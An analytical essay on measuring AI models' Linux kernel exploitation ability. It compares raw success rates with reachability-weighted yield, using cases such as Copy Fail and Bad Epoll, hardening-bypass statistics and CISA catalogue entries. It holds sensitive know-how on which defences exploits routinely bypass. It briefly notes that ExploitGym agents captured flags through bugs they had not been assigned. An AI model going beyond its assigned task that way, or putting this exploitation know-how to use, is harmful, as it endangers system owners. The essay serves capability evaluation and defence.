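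Administrators could disable the vulnerable code without a patch, but the method depended on the distribution. On Ubuntu the code is a separate module, which an early update disabled. Red Hat builds it into the kernel, so administrators had to block it with a boot setting. A survey based only on whether the module was blocked would have recorded protected Red Hat machines as exposed.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. It added Copy Fail on 1 May 2026, two days after the finder published an exploit, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability Affecting Linux* (2026) also notes. A copy of the entry at GCVE (2026) lists ransomware use as "Unknown". The CISA listing officially confirms that attackers used the bug, but there is little public information about who they were or which systems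 they attacked.

Bad Epoll (CVE-2026-46242) is a bug in epoll, which lets a program wait for activity on many files and connections at once. In *Bad Epoll*, Chung describes it as a 0-day submitted to kernelCTF that lets an unprivileged process become root. The account Schaumann reposted adds that the bug can be triggered even from Chrome's renderer sandbox and that nobody can switch epoll off. The exploit worked in 99 per cent of runs on an LTS target and 98 per cent on a COS target. As of July 2026, a full Android exploit was still in progress.

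| | Copy Fail | Bad Epoll |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rights | Local account | Any unprivileged process |
| Systems exposed by default | Ubuntu before 26.04, with some exceptions, and most Red Hat products | Kernels based on version 6.4 or later that lack the fix |
| Protection without a patch | Block the vulnerable code | No simple method |
| Evidence of attacks | CISA's catalogue | One university's tracker |

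The last cell is weak evidence. UW–Madison marks Bad Epoll as actively exploited but gives no source, and the tracker lists no related announcements for this bug. An evaluator should treat the claim as unconfirmed until a vendor or an official catalogue supports it.

Bad Epoll shows that a low yield does not necessarily mean a low threat. If a model solved only this entry in a corpus of 130, its yield would be at most 0.8 per cent. But ignoring kernel version, coverage would be close to 100 per cent, because almost any process on any Linux system can use epoll. Ubuntu 26.04's restriction on user namespaces would not reduce that coverage.

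Copy Fail is a counterexample for another reason. A model that could exploit it would get no credit unless the corpus has an entry for that part of the cryptographic interface. Copy Fail also shows how long an exploit can stay useful. The kernel's developers committed the fix on 1 April, and Red Hat released its first fixed product on 4 May, 33 days later. For 28 of those days the patch was public but no exploit was, which would have favoured a model that can work out a bug from its patch.

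The two cases show that closing user namespaces leaves some serious bugs exploitable, so a low average on a restricted system can't rule out a successful attack. They don't show that a model with a low yield could have written either exploit. Chung, a human specialist, found and exploited Bad Epoll, and calls bugs that can root Android rare.

### When a model looks for another way in

A weighted score can miss routes that a model would find only by working on the restricted system from the start. ExploitGym's agents didn't always stop when one route looked unpromising, and they captured many flags through bugs they hadn't been assigned.

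An exploit's preconditions can also change during development. STAR Labs describes a traffic control bug that its researcher first demonstrated with operations requiring CAP_NET_ADMIN on the host. The researcher then switched to operations that accept the capability in a user namespace. A tag based on the first demonstration would have made the bug look harmless on nearly every ordinary system, but the final version works on systems that permit user namespaces and have two traffic control features.

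Another bug in epoll shows the same problem with a different setting. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-CM0TCREP · torvalds/linux* (2026) describes CVE-2026-43074, which its model Claude found, and says the attack requires no special user permissions. The demonstration also used a separate io_uring bug, but the report says other bugs could do the same job. Turning off io_uring would therefore stop the demonstration as written, although a capable attacker could replace the io_uring bug with another.

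Adaptation has limits, however. STAR Labs' researcher changed the route to the bug but still needed a user namespace. Results from a permissive test can also overstate what a model would do on a restricted system, because the model may have solved a task by the easiest route and be unable to manage a harder one.

An evaluator can test directly whether a weighted score has left out a way to exploit a hardened target. The agent gets an ordinary account on a machine that matches the profile, with a kernel old enough to contain several known bugs, and may use any bug to capture the flag. If the tags mark three of the agent's solved exploits as reachable, the evaluator runs the test once with those three bugs present and again after fixing them. If the agent still captures the flag in the second test, it has found a route that the weighted score did not count. The evaluator can then identify the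 bug and correct its tags or add a new entry.

This test is closer to a real attack than a corpus of separate tasks is, but its result depends heavily on which old kernel the evaluator chooses, since one easy bug could decide every run. Using several kernels for each profile would reduce that dependence.

### Closed access and resistance to exploitation

Whether a low score comes from closed access or from defences against exploitation matters for predicting how the next model will do.

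Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Take a Deep Step into Linux Kernel Hardening Effectiveness*, assessed 51 hardening mechanisms against 121 public exploits for 102 kernel vulnerabilities. They classed 20 as effective, meaning that none of these exploits could bypass them. Each of the other 31 had at least one exploit that could bypass it.

Most of the 51 mechanisms act after an attacker has reached the vulnerable code, and none of them restricts user namespaces. But the study includes a few settings that block ordinary users from an interface, which allows a comparison.

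| Mechanism | Purpose | Exploits able to bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| BPF closed to ordinary users | Closes an interface that contains the bugs | 0 of 9 |
| userfaultfd closed to ordinary users | Closes an interface that exploits use as an aid | 66 of 68 |
| KASLR | Hides the kernel's address | 33 of 33 at one common step |
| Randomised memory caches | Makes the layout of kernel memory harder to predict | 19 of 68 |
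| KCFI | Restricts where the kernel's execution can jump | 4 or 6 of 70 (the paper gives both figures) |

The first two rows show why it is useful to tag the bug's requirements separately from the exploit's. An attacker who needs a BPF bug can't start if BPF is closed. userfaultfd, which lets a program handle some of its own memory faults, is usually a convenience for the exploit, and the researchers judged that nearly all the relevant exploits could succeed without it.

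The KASLR result shows that human experts routinely overcome this defence, so later AI models may well overcome it too, even where today's fail. The yield on a system protected mainly by KASLR could therefore rise quickly as models improve. If the yield is low because access is closed, it should rise more slowly, unless somebody finds a gap in the restriction, as happened on Ubuntu 24.04, or a bug that the restriction doesn't cover.

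Some defences against exploitation did much better than KASLR. KCFI, for instance, stopped at least 64 of 70 exploits. Evaluators therefore shouldn't treat every defence as a short delay, and they should report which defences were on instead of just whether "mitigations" were on.

For several of the 20 mechanisms, the study's tables list no exploit that faced them, so "effective" may only mean that attackers found it easier to avoid them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that unpublished exploits may exist and that their count of bypasses is a lower bound.

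The two kinds of hardening don't always occur together. The study counted the hardening features that ten distributions enabled by default in June 2025. The table combines some of those counts with the user namespace defaults from the OVSwrap tests.

| Distribution | Hardening features, June 2025 | User namespaces for ordinary users, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 12 | 27 | Open |
| Ubuntu 24.04 | 28 | Restricted, with a gap |
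| Arch | 29 | Open |
| Fedora 42 | 32 | Open |
| RHEL 10 | 33 | Unknown, but open in AlmaLinux 10.2 |
| Arch with the hardened kernel | 38 | Closed |

Fedora enabled more features than Ubuntu but let ordinary users reach more of the kernel. The totals are only a rough guide, because they count strong and weak defences equally.

MX Linux AHS, an edition for newer hardware, ranked last in the study with 17 features. It had KASLR off by default, so a test without KASLR is sometimes more realistic than it looks.

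### Bugs that attackers have used

The corpus could also mislead if attackers prefer other kinds of bug, and there is some reason to expect that they do. A bounty hunter can earn a large reward with an exploit that needs a user namespace, but a criminal who doesn't know the next victim's settings would rather have one that works everywhere. Two of the nine entries in UW–Madison's tracker, Copy Fail and Bad Epoll, are marked as exploited, and neither needs a user namespace. This is weak evidence because there are only two cases and there are doubts about one of them.

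CISA describes its *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* as the authoritative source of vulnerabilities exploited in the wild, so it is the obvious place to look for more. LinuxSecurity's *Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2025* (2025) counts seven Linux kernel additions that year. The catalogue identifies each vulnerability but usually not the access an attacker needs. The table below lists eight of its kernel entries, with what public descriptions reveal about access.

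| Vulnerability | Part of the kernel | Known requirement | User namespace needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) | Cryptographic interface | Local account | Apparently not |
| CVE-2026-53362 | IPv6 | Not given | Unknown |
| CVE-2023-0266 | Not given | Access as the "system user" | Unknown |
| CVE-2022-0492 | Control groups (cgroups) | Version 1 of cgroups enabled | Unknown |
| CVE-2021-22555 | netfilter | Not given | Probably |
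| CVE-2021-3493 | overlayfs | A flaw in how the filesystem handles user namespaces | Probably |
| CVE-2014-0196 | Not given | Not given | Unknown |
| CVE-2010-3904 | RDS | Local user and RDS support | Apparently not |

The requirement for CVE-2022-0492 comes from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel*, and several older descriptions come from stack.watch's copy of the catalogue. The answer for CVE-2021-22555 is a guess based on its subsystem.

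Two of the eight entries probably need a user namespace, two apparently don't, and four are unknown, so the share is somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent. In Google's notebook of early exploits, 11 of 15 (73 per cent) depended on a user namespace, assuming the entrants got their capabilities that way. The known-exploited bugs may need user namespaces less often, but the evidence is far too thin to adjust a score, and the eight entries are not a random sample of the catalogue. Tagging every kernel entry in the catalogue would be one of the more useful additions to this method, and someone with access to technical write-ups could do it.

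Even a fully tagged catalogue would have gaps. In May 2023 CISA listed CVE-2014-0196 and CVE-2010-3904, and SecurityWeek's *CISA: Several Old Linux Vulnerabilities Exploited in Attacks* noted that there were no public reports of malicious use of them. Outsiders can't tell from such an entry whether attackers used the bug on a server or on something else, such as an old phone. A bug's absence from the catalogue also doesn't show that nobody has used it, since some entries appear years after the bug became public.

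Hu and colleagues also left out exploits held by governments and criminals, because those weren't available for research. They argue that this doesn't affect their assessment of hardening, since researchers have already revealed many of the methods such attackers use. That argument is reasonable for methods of exploitation but doesn't extend to preconditions, because attackers can use the same method on bugs that need very different access.

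### AI-assisted discovery may change the mix

The old tags will become less useful if AI helps people find bugs with different requirements. STAR Labs' July 2026 account gives evidence on this from one practitioner, an intern at the company who found three exploitable bugs with the help of AI and other tools. One was the traffic control bug, which fits the familiar kernelCTF pattern and needs a user namespace.

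The other two were in the kernel's performance monitoring code. They need an Intel processor, a system that isn't running in a virtual machine, and a permissive setting that is the default on Red Hat-based distributions and Arch but not on Debian-based ones. According to the author, this mostly limits them to desktops, because almost all cloud systems run in virtual machines that can't use the necessary processor feature. A record with fields only for user namespaces, io_uring, capabilities and modules would wrongly count these exploits as usable on most Red Hat cloud servers. Evaluators who use such bugs also need fields for hardware and virtualisation.

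AI might instead lead many people to the same bugs. Another researcher reported the traffic control bug two days before the hacking contest the intern had prepared the exploit for. The intern was not very surprised, since the AI had found the bug without much extra context. If this is typical, AI-assisted discovery could make the corpus more clustered, at least for a while.

The epoll bugs suggest a limit on what AI finds. Claude Mythos Preview found CVE-2026-43074 but missed Bad Epoll in the same small body of code. In the account reposted by Schaumann, Chung suggests that the model may have missed it because the error can occur only in a very short interval and the kernel's main memory-error detector usually doesn't report it, but admits that nobody can know exactly why. If models are more likely to find bugs that detectors report, the new bugs they find will differ from existing ones in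 more than the access needed to exploit them.

A broader sample points to another gap. Sultan Alsawaf, an engineer at the Linux vendor CIQ, used several Claude models to sort all 481 kernel vulnerabilities published between 1 July and 23 July 2026 by severity and real exposure. The results appear in Alsawaf (2026), *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*. None seemed to call for an emergency patch on Linux systems in general, but nine were serious for particular deployments:

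- Five could be attacked over a network or by a malicious file server.
- One could let a virtual machine take over its host.
- Three required local access.

Only one of the nine descriptions mentions using a user namespace to get the necessary privileges. Most of the others describe bugs that depend on particular hardware or on a service the owner has to enable, such as a storage server. A kernelCTF corpus, in which the attacker starts with a local account, would miss most of these bugs.

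The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Alsawaf's ranking favours remote attacks and kernelCTF doesn't accept them. The list also includes vulnerabilities from every source, not just those that AI found. Most of the ratings are AI judgements that no working exploit has confirmed. Later checks overturned the ratings of two bugs that the models had first judged useful for gaining root.

Relying on such a process is risky. For example, it dismissed CVE-2026-53362 because developers had already fixed the bug and older kernels couldn't reach it, but CISA lists the bug as exploited, according to Premiere PC's unofficial copy of the catalogue text. A fix in the main kernel doesn't protect a machine until its owner installs it, so a reachability tag should never depend on whether a fix exists.

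Still, the work cost only about $192, or 40 cents per vulnerability. That makes it practical to have models draft tags for new bugs every month and have people check the tags that affect the score most. An evaluator could then compare the preconditions of recent bugs with those in the corpus and recalculate the yield when the two diverge.

### What the raw score gets wrong

The objections so far are reasons not to treat a low weighted score as reassurance, but the raw success rate can overstate the danger. A developer who relies on it might put too much effort into safeguards against kernel exploitation and neglect other uses of the model that would do more harm.

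Defenders face a similar problem, because severity scores that ignore exposure can understate a danger as well as exaggerate it. Alsawaf complains that these scores barely distinguish the vulnerabilities that matter from those that affect almost nobody. Copy Fail's score of 7.8 out of 10 gave little warning of its importance. Red Hat first rated it Moderate and sped up its fixes only after the exploit became public.

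The raw rate also doesn't show the benefit of closing access, because it is measured on the test machine and doesn't change when real systems do. In the worked example with 20 invented entries, the raw rate was 50 per cent and the yield was 26 per cent. If the owners of every system in that example blocked user namespaces, the yield would fall to 12 per cent. If they switched off io_uring instead, it would fall only to 19 per cent. The raw rate would stay at 50 per cent in both cases, so an organisation looking only at that number would have no reason to make either change or to prefer one over the other.

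Coverage would stay at 100 per cent after both changes, because one solved exploit has no special requirements. Blocking user namespaces would leave an attacker with far fewer options, but the owners would still have to patch the bug that exploit uses. Someone might put off the patch after seeing only the yield, or decide that the restriction was pointless after seeing only the coverage.

### Which decisions suit each measure

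| Decision | Measure to start with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How strictly should a developer control access to a model? | Raw success rate, with a list of solved exploits that need little access | The developer can't choose which systems attackers will target |
| Which setting should an organisation close first? | Reachable yield, recalculated with each setting closed | It shows how much each change would reduce the usable exploits |
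| Can a patch wait for the normal schedule? | Coverage, with the preconditions of the individual exploit | One usable exploit may be enough |
| Are a system's defences against exploitation working? | Success among reachable entries, with each defence on and off | It leaves out failures caused by closed access |

A developer should be especially careful about using a low yield to justify weaker safeguards. The deployment weights describe current systems, but attackers may keep using the model after those systems' settings change, and they can choose to attack the most permissive systems. A high raw rate and a low yield are a better reason to study how the model behaves on restricted machines than to release it with fewer controls.

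An organisation that knows its own settings can rely more on the yield, as long as it uses the figure to compare options. If the yield on its servers is 5 per cent with user namespaces blocked and 40 per cent with them open, blocking them is probably worth some inconvenience. The 5 per cent is not the probability of a successful attack, which also depends on whether an attacker can get a foothold, which bugs remain unpatched, and how many attempts they can make before somebody notices.
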